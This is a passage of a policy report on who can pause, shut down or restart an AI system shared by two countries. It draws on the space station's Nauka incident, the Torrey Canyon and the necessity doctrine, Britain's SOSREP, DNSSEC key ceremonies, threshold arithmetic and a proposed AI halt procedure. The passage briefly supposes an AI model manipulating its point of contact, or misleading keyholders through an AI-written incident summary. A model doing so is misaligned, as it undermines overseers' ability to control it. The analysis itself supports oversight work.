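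7. After about 15 minutes Nauka's thrusters died down, reportedly because they had run out of propellant. The controllers then stopped the station, which was upside down, and turned it back.

The episode took about an hour. Accounts differ on who started Zvezda's thrusters. The New York Times credits the crew, while Odyssey describes controllers in Houston reconfiguring the station to use them. Either way, the Americans needed Russian equipment and the Russians needed American communications, and neither side appears to have waited for its government.

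Scoville had been in charge for only moments, but he had seven years' experience as a flight director and had led earlier preparations for Nauka's arrival. He credited the team's calm to training exercises. Kathleen Hicks, by contrast, did not know why she was taking over some of the US defense secretary's powers in January 2024.

The station's commander, the Japanese astronaut Akihiko Hoshide, had emergency powers and could have acted without Houston when contact with the ground failed twice, for four minutes and for seven. The partners had also prepared for problems. NASA's Goddard research center reports that one of its teams received a request for backup support two days before the docking.

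The controllers had to act on poor information. NASA first reported that the station had tipped by 45 degrees, then five days later corrected the figure to about 540 degrees. Anyone reviewing an emergency decision should judge it by what the person on duty could have known at the time.

The serious failure was that nobody could turn Nauka off. Russia had jurisdiction over the module and Scoville was directing the station, but engineers had not yet set up a way to command Nauka through the station because the module had only just docked. If it had carried more propellant, Nauka's thrusters and the station's might have pushed against each other for over an hour. The partners should have had a working off switch before they attached the module, and countries sharing an AI system should require one before connecting a new model to it.

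### Who must agree to bring the station down

The 1998 agreement has no article on disposing of the station. NASA's *The International Space Station Transition Plan* describes a safe descent as the shared responsibility of the five space agencies. NASA's *International Space Station Deorbit Analysis Summary* (2024) points out that the agency does not own the whole station. NASA therefore probably could not lawfully destroy the other partners' modules without their consent. It also needs Russia's practical help, because Russian thrusters keep the station in orbit.

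A partner cannot keep the station in orbit by refusing to cooperate. Air resistance slowly pulls it down, and without regular boosts it would fall in roughly one to two years. Large pieces could land in populated areas. NASA considered moving the station to a higher orbit, about 500 miles up, but a damaging collision with debris would be likely there within four years, compared with about 51 years at its present height.

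GAO (2026), the audit office that works for Congress, sets out the current plan:

- In 2027, NASA will assess whether to go ahead or keep the station running longer.
- In early to mid-2028, air resistance and maneuvers by the Russian segment will begin lowering it.
- In mid-2029, NASA will launch a special spacecraft, built by SpaceX, that will attach to the station.
- At the end of 2030 or in early 2031, after the crew has left, that spacecraft will push the station into a remote part of the ocean.

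The dates could slip. The inspector general called the schedule for the SpaceX craft unrealistic because it allows about five and a half years from contract to first operational flight, while NASA's major spaceflight programs have averaged about eight and a half. NASA also wants a replacement station first, and *NASA Seeks US Industry Plans for Commercial Space Stations* (Taveau, 2026) reports that the agency was still asking companies for proposals in October 2026. Any extension would need the partners' support. It would also be riskier, since the head of NASA's safety panel warned that the margin for managing the station's risks had shrunk "to an alarming level", quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next*.

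Russia has formally committed to the station only through 2028, the year its thrusters are due to start lowering it. NASA officials told GAO that the partners had confirmed their support until 2030, but that NASA was still working out with Roscosmos how much help the Russian agency would give.

The United States pays most of the station's costs. NASA spends about $3 billion a year on the station, and the partners divide the shared running costs according to their contributions. NASA's contract with SpaceX for the descent craft is worth $843 million, not including the launch. Under the 1998 agreement, each partner's payments depend on the money its government approves, so a promise to help with the descent could go unfulfilled if future budgets don't fund it.

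### Plans for an early descent

In March 2014 the European Space Agency wrote to NASA about the partners' "shared responsibility" for an emergency re-entry. The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, published the letter. NASA and Roscosmos adopted a contingency plan in December 2016, but it did not assign roles. Their September 2023 revision did not settle who would provide the propellant or the money. They signed an agreement on roles and responsibilities in July 2024, but were still negotiating over propellant and funding that September.

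Under the plan, each agency would use its own equipment to control the station's height and orientation. Until the SpaceX craft arrives, they would have to rely on Russian cargo ships for the final push, and NASA says these lack the margin to reduce the danger to the public to an acceptable level. The station has not needed an emergency descent in 25 years, but if a collision had crippled it in 2020, the partners would have had to negotiate their duties while it was falling.

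### Minutes, months and years

| Decision | Who decides | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Nauka's thrusters | The flight director on duty, with Russian controllers | Minutes |
| Replace a damaged crew capsule | The partners' joint management team and the agencies | About three months from the damage to the capsule's empty return |
| Assign roles for an early descent | NASA and Roscosmos, with review by the US State Department | December 2016 to July 2024 |
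| End the station as planned | The US government and its partners | At least three years from NASA's assessment to re-entry |

In December 2022, a Russian Soyuz capsule docked at the station began leaking coolant. The partners had no rule for a damaged return vehicle, but their joint management team could meet quickly, and they agreed to send another Soyuz. The three crew members due to return in the damaged capsule spent over a year in space instead of about six months. NASA later wrote a plan for damaged return vehicles.

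Decisions in orbit are quick because the partners have already agreed who makes them, and most can be reversed. Disposing of the station is permanent and expensive, so it deserves years of discussion. But an accident could force the partners to decide on an early descent at any time, so planning for one should not take years.

NASA and Roscosmos have left a similar gap in their response to an air leak in a Russian part of the station. NASA raised the leak to its highest risk rating in 2024. Roscosmos was confident that it could shut the hatch before the leak became untenable, but the inspector general found that the two agencies had not agreed on what leak rate would be untenable. Engineers had failed to settle this question in years, so a flight director might have to decide it within minutes if the leak suddenly worsened.

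The owners of a paused AI system have more time, because its encrypted weights will not fall out of the sky.

### What a shared AI system lacks

The station's legal structure depends on having parts that can each belong to one country. A Japanese module, for example, has one owner and one location. Two countries cannot usefully divide a model's weights, because half the weights will not work without the rest. If each country holds a complete copy, either can restart the model after the other has shut it down. But they can divide the equipment around the model. Each country could keep jurisdiction over its own data center, staff and grid connection, while a joint duty desk directed the whole system.

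The station's partners also have a strong common interest in an emergency, because their astronauts breathe the same air. When countries share an AI system, their interests may overlap much less, since a shutdown could black out one country's hospitals and barely affect another's.

Joint experience is also hard to replace. Crews train as a team before they fly, and by 2021 American and Russian controllers had been running the station together for over two decades. Because of that experience, Scoville could believe his Russian counterparts at once when they told him that Nauka had no off switch. An engineer at a cloud firm would not have that reason to trust a foreign official she had never spoken to.

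AI companies also replace their models far more often than space agencies replace modules, so a drill on last year's model may be of little use. The two countries' duty officers should practice together, stopping each new version before it goes into service.

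## The Torrey Canyon and Britain's single decision-maker for ships in danger

The space station's partners agreed on who controls what before they launched the first module. Britain had no such agreement in March 1967, when the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, ran onto rocks off Cornwall and the British government bombed it. The case helped shape the international rules on when one country may disable or destroy something that belongs to another. Britain later dealt with a related problem at home by letting one official decide alone what to do when a ship is in danger.

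### Ten days on the rocks

The *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on March 18 with about 119,000 tons of crude oil on board. The rocks lay outside British territorial waters, where a ship is generally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. The ship flew Liberia's flag, so Britain needed Liberia's consent to intervene, and no treaty had given that consent in advance. The ship was also privately owned, and a Dutch salvage company was trying to refloat it.

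The salvage failed, and the tanker began to break up on March 26. Two days later British military aircraft started bombing it to burn the oil still inside. By then a lot of oil had escaped, and some had reached Cornish beaches.

The government gave no legal justification. It stressed the extreme danger and said it had decided to bomb only after every other method had failed. No country protested, but this is weaker evidence that the bombing was legal than it seems, because Liberia had little to gain by defending a wreck that was polluting other countries' coasts.

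The ten days of waiting harmed the coast but improved Britain's legal position, since the government could show what it had already tried. A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI system in another country would face the same trade-off, but would probably have hours instead of days.

### Necessity

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Article 25 covers *necessity*, a plea that can excuse a state for breaking an obligation in an emergency, and the Commission's commentary on it uses the *Torrey Canyon* as an example. The articles are not a treaty, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the main conditions for necessity, then still in draft, were part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

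A state has to meet all of these conditions:

- **Essential interest.** The state is protecting something essential, such as its people's safety or its natural environment.
- **Grave and imminent peril.** The evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. A mere possibility is not enough, though some uncertainty is acceptable, and a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive.
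- **Only way.** No other lawful course would work. A more expensive or less convenient alternative defeats the plea, and so does cooperation with other states if it would remove the danger.
- **No serious harm to others' essential interests.** This protects the state whose rights are at stake and the international community as a whole.
- **No exclusion.** The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.
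- **No substantial contribution.** The state did not help to create the emergency in any significant way.

Necessity excuses only what is strictly needed, and the state must meet its obligation again once the danger has passed. Necessity never excuses a breach of the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression. The state that relies on it also cannot be the only judge of whether it has met the conditions.

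Hungary failed this test in the 1997 case. Citing environmental dangers, it had abandoned its part of a Danube dam project that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. The court was not convinced that this was the only way to deal with the dangers, and found that Hungary had helped bring the situation about.

Russia's action in 1893 is closer to a pause. Hunters were threatening to wipe out a population of fur seals on the high seas, and the hunting season was about to begin. Russia banned hunting in the area, called the ban provisional, and offered to negotiate a lasting agreement with Britain.

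States have also abused the plea of necessity. Germany used it to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which is one reason the Commission worded Article 25 as a prohibition with exceptions.

Article 27 leaves open whether a state with a valid plea must pay compensation for material losses, and it sets no amount. After the *Torrey Canyon*, Britain and France recovered part of their own costs from the ship's owners.

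### The 1969 convention

In November 1969, governments adopted a treaty that removed some of this uncertainty. The *International Convention relating to intervention on the high seas* (Tractatenblad, 1970) lets a coastal state act on the high seas after a shipping accident if oil pollution poses a "grave and imminent danger" to its coast or related interests, and if major harm can reasonably be expected. The state does not have to wait for a spill. Related interests include fishing, tourism, public health and wildlife, so a government does not have to argue about whether a holiday beach is "essential".

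Before acting, the coastal state must consult the other affected states, particularly the one whose flag the ship flies. It must also notify any owners or companies it knows are likely to be affected, and consider their views. It may ask independent experts from a list for advice, but none of these states, owners, companies or experts can veto its decision.

In "cases of extreme urgency" the coastal state may skip these steps or break off talks that have already begun, so a flag state cannot prevent action by not answering. The coastal state must promptly tell everyone concerned what it has done.

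The action must be in proportion to the damage, and the convention lists what to weigh: how large and likely the damage is if nobody acts, whether the action is likely to work, and what harm the action itself would do. The action must end as soon as it has achieved its purpose.

A state that does more than is reasonable must pay compensation, but only for the damage caused by the excess. If bombing a tanker was reasonable, its owner bears the loss. Disputes that negotiation cannot settle go to conciliation and then to arbitration, and the state that acted cannot refuse on the ground that the owner should first have sued in that state's courts.

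The convention took effect on May 6, 1975, eight years after the accident, according to *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, a summary by IMO, the United Nations shipping agency. A later protocol, mentioned by IAPH, an association of ports, extended it from oil to other substances. The convention exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would leave out military systems, which may be among the most dangerous.

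### The Sea Empress and the Donaldson review

The convention settled when Britain could act against a foreign ship, but not who in Britain should decide. In February 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven in Wales and lost about 72,000 tonnes of oil. Maritime Journal's *UK marks 25 years of life and vessel-saving SOSREP* describes how communities, environmental groups and politicians became involved alongside the owner, insurers and salvors. HM Coastguard blames the poor outcome on a response that lacked priorities, leadership and decisions.

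Lord Donaldson, a senior judge, reviewed how the government commands operations involving ships in danger and recommended that one person should represent central government and make the urgent decisions. Ministers published his report on March 15, 1999, with an interim reply to each of its 26 recommendations, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament (*HC Deb 15 March 1999 vol 327 c474W*, 1999). The first Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention (SOSREP) took office that October.

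The SOSREP uses powers that belong to government ministers. The law allows a direction only if an accident has created a risk to safety or of pollution and the direction is necessary to deal with that risk. According to the UK government's *UK Powers of Intervention*, the direction can require any action, including destroying a ship. The power covers safety risks up to 12 nautical miles from the coast and pollution risks up to 200 nautical miles, or to the midpoint between the UK and a neighboring country.

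The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The United Kingdom National Contingency Plan for Responding to Marine Pollution Incidents* (2024) lets the SOSREP decide "without delay and without recourse to higher authority" where the public interest requires it. The SOSREP consults others when there is time but does not have to follow their advice. The SOSREP can also overrule a harbor master who refuses to let a damaged ship in, except at naval ports. If there is no time to write an order, the SOSREP can give it orally and confirm it in writing later.

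Ministers have less room to interfere than they had in 1996. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The National Contingency Plan* (2014), an earlier version of the plan, gives the central government's crisis committees no power over a maritime operation that the SOSREP controls. Stephan Hennig, the SOSREP since 2018, told IUMI (2025), an association of marine insurers, that senior politicians can still take the decision back, but only during the incident. A minister who dislikes the SOSREP's plan must therefore take responsibility while the outcome is still uncertain, or leave the decision alone.

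Letting an existing plan continue also counts as a decision. The 2024 plan quotes Donaldson's view that "no action" "tacitly involves positive approval of, and responsibility for, the existing plan". By that standard, OpenAI's on-call staff approved the hacking test on June 27 when they advised against stopping it.

### The MSC Napoli

In January 2007 a storm in the English Channel cracked the hull of the container ship *MSC Napoli*, and its crew abandoned it. Tugs began towing it toward Portland, a harbor on the south coast of England, but its condition worsened. The SOSREP ordered the salvors to run it aground off the coast of Devon.

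Hennig, who was not yet in the post, told HM Coastguard that the choice was between grounding the ship and letting it break apart in the Channel. "No one was happy about it at the time," he said, but almost everyone later agreed it was right. He is not a neutral judge of his own office, and nobody can know whether the ship would have reached Portland. Still, salvors can pump fuel from a ship in shallow water much more easily than from one that has sunk in pieces.

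Grounding the ship also moved the danger, and containers washed ashore on a Devon beach that might otherwise have been spared. A committee with a member from each stretch of coast would have found it hard to choose which beach to put at risk. The SOSREP could choose because the post represents the whole country, but would have a much weaker claim to choose between a British beach and a French one. No official holds such a post for two countries that share an AI system.

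People who carry out these orders take a legal risk. A harbor master could face prosecution for pollution after admitting a leaking ship, or for refusing a direction. According to the 2024 plan, prosecuting someone for obeying is unlikely to be in the public interest, but a legal indemnity is also unlikely to be available. A cloud firm's night engineer would need stronger legal protection before halting a foreign customer's model on an official's order.

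### Cover and review

The SOSREP has a permanent deputy who handles real emergencies. IMarEST's *Lisa Tuckwell*, a profile of the deputy appointed in 2019, credits her with leading the response to several major accidents, including the one involving the tanker *Stena Immaculate*. This experience is better preparation than simply being named deputy, because salvors and harbor masters have already worked under her direction. HM Coastguard's *What is the Secretary of State’s Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention?* names a deputy but does not explain when the deputy takes over, or who decides if neither the SOSREP nor the deputy can be reached.

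A deputy also helps when a planned succession goes wrong. In 2017 the government appointed Les Chapman and had him work beside the outgoing SOSREP for several months, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Maritime & Coastguard Agency appoints new SOSRep*. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reported that Chapman had left the year before Hennig's appointment. Hennig had been the deputy since 2017, so the post went to someone who already knew the work.

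Hennig told IUMI that accidents are now rarer but more complicated, and that younger responders lack the practice their predecessors had. The agency holds a simulation exercise every 18 months, with smaller exercises in between, and publishes a report on each simulation. Officials who oversee AI systems will also have few real emergencies to learn from, so they will depend on exercises even more.

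After an incident, the SOSREP leads the review of the overall response. This is the weakest part of the arrangement, because the person who made the main decisions also judges how well they worked. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch has a separate legal duty to investigate accidents, and the SOSREP must let its inspectors aboard as soon as it is safe. But an inquiry into why a ship's hull cracked might not examine whether the SOSREP should have grounded the ship.

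### Disabling another country's servers

Suppose in the grid example the model is about to black out the first country. The servers are in the second country, where neither the cloud firm nor the government answers. The first country's government cannot order the cloud firm to stop the servers, as it could order a company under its own laws, but its engineers could break into the firm's network and stop them. The table applies Article 25 to that act.

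| Condition | *Torrey Canyon* | Servers in the second country |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | The English coast | Electricity supply, very probably |
| Grave and imminent peril | Oil was already escaping | Met if engineers confirm that the commands will soon cut power; one unexplained alarm is too little |
| Only way | Salvage had failed | Not met if the first country can disconnect its own grid, even at high cost |
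| No serious harm to others' essential interests | Liberia lost little | Not met if the second country's hospitals would lose power |
| No exclusion | No treaty ruled out the plea | Depends on what the two countries have signed |
| No substantial contribution | Britain had not caused the grounding | Doubtful if the first government had ignored earlier warnings |

The "only way" condition would usually decide the matter. If a grid operator can disconnect its own control room, its government has a lawful alternative and could not break into foreign servers just to avoid the expense of disconnecting. The case for breaking in is stronger when disconnecting would not help, for example if the model is attacking the first country's systems over the internet by many routes. Unanswered calls also strengthen the case, but a government that had only one telephone number to try would struggle to show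 that it had exhausted the alternatives.

If halting the servers ends the danger, necessity does not also excuse deleting the model weights. Once the danger has passed, the first country must stop interfering and let the owner restart the system. The country could still owe compensation to the cloud firm's other customers.

The 1969 convention would not cover bombing the data center, because it applies only on the high seas, where the *Torrey Canyon* lay, and the data center stands on another country's territory. An air strike would also fall under the ban on using force between states, which has its own rules, and the Commission did not intend Article 25 to settle such cases. The government would need another legal ground, such as self-defense or authorization by the UN Security Council. Breaking into the servers is harder to classify, because states disagree about when a cyber operation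 violates another country's sovereignty.

A government has a strong reason to want some right to act. Without one, its citizens could lose electricity, and perhaps their lives, because an official abroad was asleep. Governments will probably act anyway, as Britain did when it bombed the Torrey Canyon, and it is better for them to do so under agreed limits than to invent a justification afterwards. Pausing an AI system is also far less drastic than bombing a ship.

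Evidence about a model is much harder to check than evidence about a tanker on the rocks. Anyone could see the oil in 1967, but only a few engineers could tell whether a model's commands were malicious, mistaken or forged. A hostile government could invent an emergency to disable a rival's system, and one acting in good faith could misread its own alarm. The second country might mistake the intrusion for an attack and retaliate before anyone explained it. The intrusion might also fail because a model, unlike a tanker, can have copies elsewhere.

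For two countries without a prior agreement, these dangers outweigh the benefits in all but the most extreme cases. The balance changes if they have agreed beforehand which servers each may pause, what evidence it needs and how soon it must report. The 1969 convention is a good starting point for such an agreement, especially its rule that a state may act without consulting first in urgent cases but must still report afterwards. Each country could also appoint an official like the SOSREP, with a deputy, so that the other knows whom to call.

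## Unreachable keyholders and lost keys

Britain's official for ships in danger has one deputy, so if neither can be reached, there could be nobody to decide. Threshold approval, or the k-of-n rule, draws on a larger group by letting any k of its n members approve an action. Cryptography can enforce this by splitting a secret key among the members so that any k of them can use it together, while fewer than k learn nothing about it. If k is too high, a few absences lock everyone out, and if it is too low, one or two people can misuse the key. The managers of the internet's naming system came close to a lockout in 2020, and an association of cryptographers had one in 2025.

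### Splitting a secret

If two people each hold five digits of a ten-digit safe combination, each has only 100,000 combinations left to try instead of ten billion, and if either loses their digits, neither can open the safe. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret that avoids both problems. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, whereas any number of lines pass through a single point.

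Suppose any two of Anna, Ben and Chloe should be able to recover the secret number 5. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock with 11 hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 13 becomes 2.

1. The person who sets up the system, the dealer, picks a random slope, here 8. The line is y = 5 + 8x, and the secret is its height at x = 0.
2. Anna gets the height at x = 1, which is 13, or 2 on the clock. Ben gets the height at x = 2, which is 21, or 10 on the clock. Chloe gets the height at x = 3, which is 29, or 7 on the clock.
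3. Later, Anna and Ben compare their points. The line rises from 2 to 10 in one step, so its slope is 8. One step back from Anna's point, its height is 2 − 8 = −6, which is 5 on the clock.

Anna cannot narrow down the secret from her point alone. A secret of 0 would fit her point with a slope of 2, and a secret of 1 would fit with a slope of 1. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits her point with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 11 remain equally likely.

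For a three-of-five rule, the dealer uses a curve, y = s + ax + bx², where s is the secret and a and b are random. It takes three points to determine the curve. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a very large prime number.

With this method, the dealer and anyone who recombines the shares learn the key, so either could keep a copy and later act alone. A holder who submits a false share also spoils the result, and the basic method does not reveal who did it. Designers can avoid exposing the key by locking it inside a sealed device, or by having each holder do part of the calculation separately so that nobody assembles the whole key.

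### The key at the root of the internet

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers detect forged addresses. Each level of the system authenticates the level below, in a chain that starts from a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA department.

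IANA keeps copies of the key at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The copies are stored in hardware security modules, sealed devices that can sign with the key without revealing it. Each site has a spare module, and the other site has duplicates, according to ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021).

Volunteers from around the world control access. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 "cryptographic officers" (seven for each site), seven people who hold shares for rebuilding the key, and 12 backup representatives. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the naming system, can serve.

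IANA holds a signing ceremony about every three months. An officer brings a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site, which contains a card that helps to activate the module. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the site's seven officers. They insert their cards one at a time, and the module then signs the keys that Verisign will use for the next quarter. The officers also watch every step and vouch for it afterwards. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, a ceremony usually lasts three to four hours, and IANA invites more than three officers in case someone's flight is late.

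Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. The PIN therefore protects nothing, and security depends on the boxes, the building and the witnesses.

If every module failed, any five of the seven recovery shareholders could unlock an encrypted backup of the root key. This is secret sharing in the strict sense, because their shares combine to form the backup's encryption key. Each shareholder must prove once a year that they still have their share, so that IANA can discover a loss while enough shares remain.

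### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in California found a faulty lock on a safe that held critical equipment. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that a locksmith needed 20 hours to drill it out, and that participants spent three extra nights in hotels. The delay was the first in ten years. By Saturday afternoon the safe was open and IANA was preparing to start, according to *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020), a notice from Kim Davies, the head of IANA.

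IANA postponed its root key signing ceremony in 2020 because a safe needed repair, not because keyholders were missing. A threshold, which requires only some of the keyholders, allows for absences, but it didn't help here because all of them needed the same safe. IANA's protection was its second site, in Virginia, where it could move the ceremony if the repair failed (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, IANA, 2020).

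The next Root KSK Ceremony was due in Virginia on April 23, but the pandemic had closed borders. Davies explained on March 31 in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020) that some officers had withdrawn and others could not get flights. He was not highly confident that enough of them would come.

ICANN also had a deadline, because the existing signatures would expire. From July, computers that check DNSSEC signatures would have started rejecting genuine addresses, and people around the world would have been unable to reach websites by name. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four options, from most to least desirable, and who could decide to move on from each.

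| Option | What would happen | Who could move to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ceremony in Virginia as planned, with at least three officers | The head of IANA |
| B | Ceremony on another date with the three officers who lived in the United States | ICANN's president, if it could not happen by May 8 or looked too uncertain |
| C | Ceremony in California with local staff, and officers taking part remotely | ICANN's board, if it could not happen by June 19 |
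| D | No more signing, and an appeal to network operators worldwide to turn off DNSSEC checks | Nobody, as this was the last resort |

This is a good model for any plan that has to work without its usual decision-makers. More drastic steps required more senior approval, and the dates kept people from waiting indefinitely for conditions to improve.

ICANN's internal policy committee changed the rules on April 6 to allow these options. The board approved the plan on April 16, with one director absent and all others voting in favor. The board authorized the chief executive, or someone he designated, to carry it out in consultation with the head of IANA. They chose option C.

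By April 14, before the board voted, IANA was arranging for four officers to send their credentials to four people in the Los Angeles area, according to a message from Davies in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (Sarras, 2020). The officers wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material and sent them in tamper-evident bags. IANA needed only three of the four keys, and staff could have returned the bags unopened if the board had refused.

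On April 23, seven people held the ceremony in California. The officers watched by video and could raise concerns through a separate chat. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that the staff produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, from July 2020 through March 2021. ICANN would not need another ceremony until about February 2021.

The extra time was useful because the pandemic had not ended by then. In December the board approved a second ceremony with seven local staff for February 11, 2021, again to sign three quarters ahead, according to *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan* (Pavez, 2020).

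Signing ahead is risky because each signature authenticates a key that Verisign will use months later, and if that key leaks in the meantime, a signature already in circulation is hard to withdraw. IANA's policy therefore normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. Both IANA's operating company and Verisign must consent to the emergency exception, with approval from senior managers at each. IANA must also keep the extra signatures itself and release them on the normal schedule.

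Option C weakened the volunteers' role more than the time limit. ICANN's staff held both the equipment and the officers' keys, although the officers exist to prevent ICANN from using the root key alone. Even in normal times, the officers have no absolute veto. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes and film themselves doing it if officers are unavailable and there is no time to reschedule or send for their keys. IANA has accepted that its staff could break in, provided that they cannot easily do so in secret. For a service that billions of people use, that risk is better than a lockout.

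IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* ranks unavailable keyholders as a medium-level incident and a lost or compromised root key as a high-level one. This is sensible because absent keyholders usually return, but a lost key may never be recovered.

### The cryptographers' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is the main academic society for cryptography. In October and November 2025 it held a month-long online election for seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*. The election used Helios, a voting system that encrypts ballots and relies on several trustees to decrypt the result. Each trustee makes a private key and later uses it to calculate one part of the decryption, so nobody has to assemble a complete key.

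The association had three trustees, and nobody could read the election result unless all three supplied their parts. Two did, but the third had irretrievably lost the private key, which IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". On November 21 the association voided the election and began a new one with the same candidates and list of voters, due to end on December 20. The trustee who lost the key resigned, and the association appointed a replacement.

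The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to learn the outcome early or read individual votes. It announced that it would lower the threshold to two keys and give trustees a written procedure. It did not say in the announcement whether the new threshold would apply to the rerun, but in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier understood that it would.

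Readers of Schneier's post noticed that the new rule lets two trustees collude, which the old one prevented. One reader suggested requiring three of five trustees instead. That would have protected better against both collusion and lost keys, since any two trustees would still be unable to decrypt the votes alone, and the election could survive the loss of two keys. But it would have required two more people who would look after a key properly. Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the *New York Times* that managing secret keys is the hardest part, "even among the world's best cryptographers", as quoted in Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem*.

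The association could ask its members to vote again, but the owners of an AI system might not have a second chance. If a company encrypts a model's weights, splits the only key among three people and requires all three shares to decrypt them, losing one share has the same effect as deleting the model. If each holder has a 2 percent chance of permanently losing a share, the chance of losing the model is about 6 percent. If any three of five shares are enough, the model is lost only when at least three holders lose their shares, which happens in about one case in 13,000.

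### The arithmetic of thresholds

The binomial formula shows what each rule gains and gives up. If each of n holders can be reached with probability p, and one holder's absence doesn't affect another's, the chance of reaching at least k of them is:

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

Suppose a shutdown requires two of three keyholders, and each independently answers nine times out of ten. All three answer with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Exactly two answer with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, since any one of the three could be the absentee. The probability that at least two answer is therefore 0.972.

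The same formula gives the chance of a wrongful act when p is instead the probability that a holder makes a mistake, takes a bribe or gives in to a threat. The table uses 0.01 for this probability.

| Rule | Chance of reaching enough holders | Chance that enough holders act wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.972 | 0.0003 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.729 | 0.000001 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.00001 |
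| 3 of 7 (root key officers) | 0.9998 | 0.00003 |
| 5 of 7 (root key recovery) | 0.974 | 0.000000002 |

On these assumptions, the cryptographers' original rule, which required all three keyholders, fails more than a quarter of the time. So would ICANN's option B, which needed all three American officers. The military two-person rule, when it names two particular people, also fails if either is unavailable.

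Three of five does better than two of three in both columns, because adding holders makes it easier to find enough of them, while raising the threshold makes a conspiracy harder. IANA needs officers every quarter, so its rule for them makes them easy to assemble. It would need the recovery shareholders only after a disaster, and a group of them could rebuild the key elsewhere if they also had the backup, so its rule for them makes a conspiracy very unlikely.

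The number of holders required to pause an AI system should depend on how much harm a wrongful pause and a missed one would each do. Suppose that each of three holders has a 1 percent chance of wrongly supporting a pause in a given year, and that a real emergency happens once a year. Requiring two holders instead of one prevents about 0.029 wrongful pauses a year but adds about 0.027 missed necessary pauses. One holder should then be enough if missing a necessary pause would do more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a wrongful pause. If real emergencies happen only once in ten years, that ratio rises to about 11.

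Mistakenly pausing a research test does little harm, so one keyholder should be enough to order a pause. For a model that runs hospital services, the right number is less clear because it depends on how often real emergencies happen, which nobody knows well. Deletion can wait, so requiring many keyholders to approve it does little harm. Restarting a paused system can usually wait too, but there must be more keyholders than the number needed to approve a restart, or a few lost key shares could make the pause permanent.

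### One event that stops everyone

All these figures are valid only if the holders' absences are independent, which they were not in April 2020. Inviting a fourth or fifth officer protects a ceremony against a delayed flight, but not against a pandemic that stops all the officers from traveling.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a single event, such as a phone network failure, cuts off every holder. No threshold can be met then, and the figures in the table apply only the other 95 percent of the time. The overall chance of reaching enough holders is therefore 0.95 times the figure in the table. It falls from 0.972 to 0.923 for two of three holders and from 0.991 to 0.942 for three of five. For three of seven it is 0.9498, and adding more holders cannot raise it above 0.95.

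Once a group has a few spare members, giving them different ways to respond helps more than adding people. One could have a satellite phone, another could live on a different continent, and none should have to travel to approve a pause. ICANN signed in advance, so it had to assemble its keyholders only once in nine months instead of once a quarter. People can likewise grant permission in advance to keep a system running, but this does not help in an unexpected emergency. If nobody can be reached then, a default to stop may be the only protection left.

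Keyholders may also all approve the same wrongful act if they rely on the same forged message or the same AI-written summary of an incident. A 1-in-1,000 chance of such a deception is about a hundred times the risk the table gives for three of five. The risk of a shared mistake is lower if each keyholder checks the evidence through a different source.

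## A plan for an AI system shared by two countries

Besides setting a threshold for how many people must agree, two countries that share an AI system have to decide who acts in the first few minutes and who may later switch the system back on. Researchers have proposed parts of such a procedure for AI, but their main recommendations do not include a list of who takes over when decision-makers cannot be reached.

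### Pause procedures proposed for AI

The most detailed procedure comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI, and describes how its staff could stop a training run:

1. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, may call a halt on suspecting extreme and imminent danger.
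2. A "point of contact", a post that senior staff hold in rotation, carries it out. This person has no dealings with the model while on duty, so the model cannot manipulate them.
3. The staff who called the halt justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams, perhaps within the hour. A credible threat goes to the board and a senior government official a few hours later.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause or resume. Before it lets training resume, the technical teams must present evidence that this would be safe, and she suggests requiring more than a simple majority.

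The president could also order a halt, but only through the point of contact. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data center cut off from outside networks, so a remote switch would not work.

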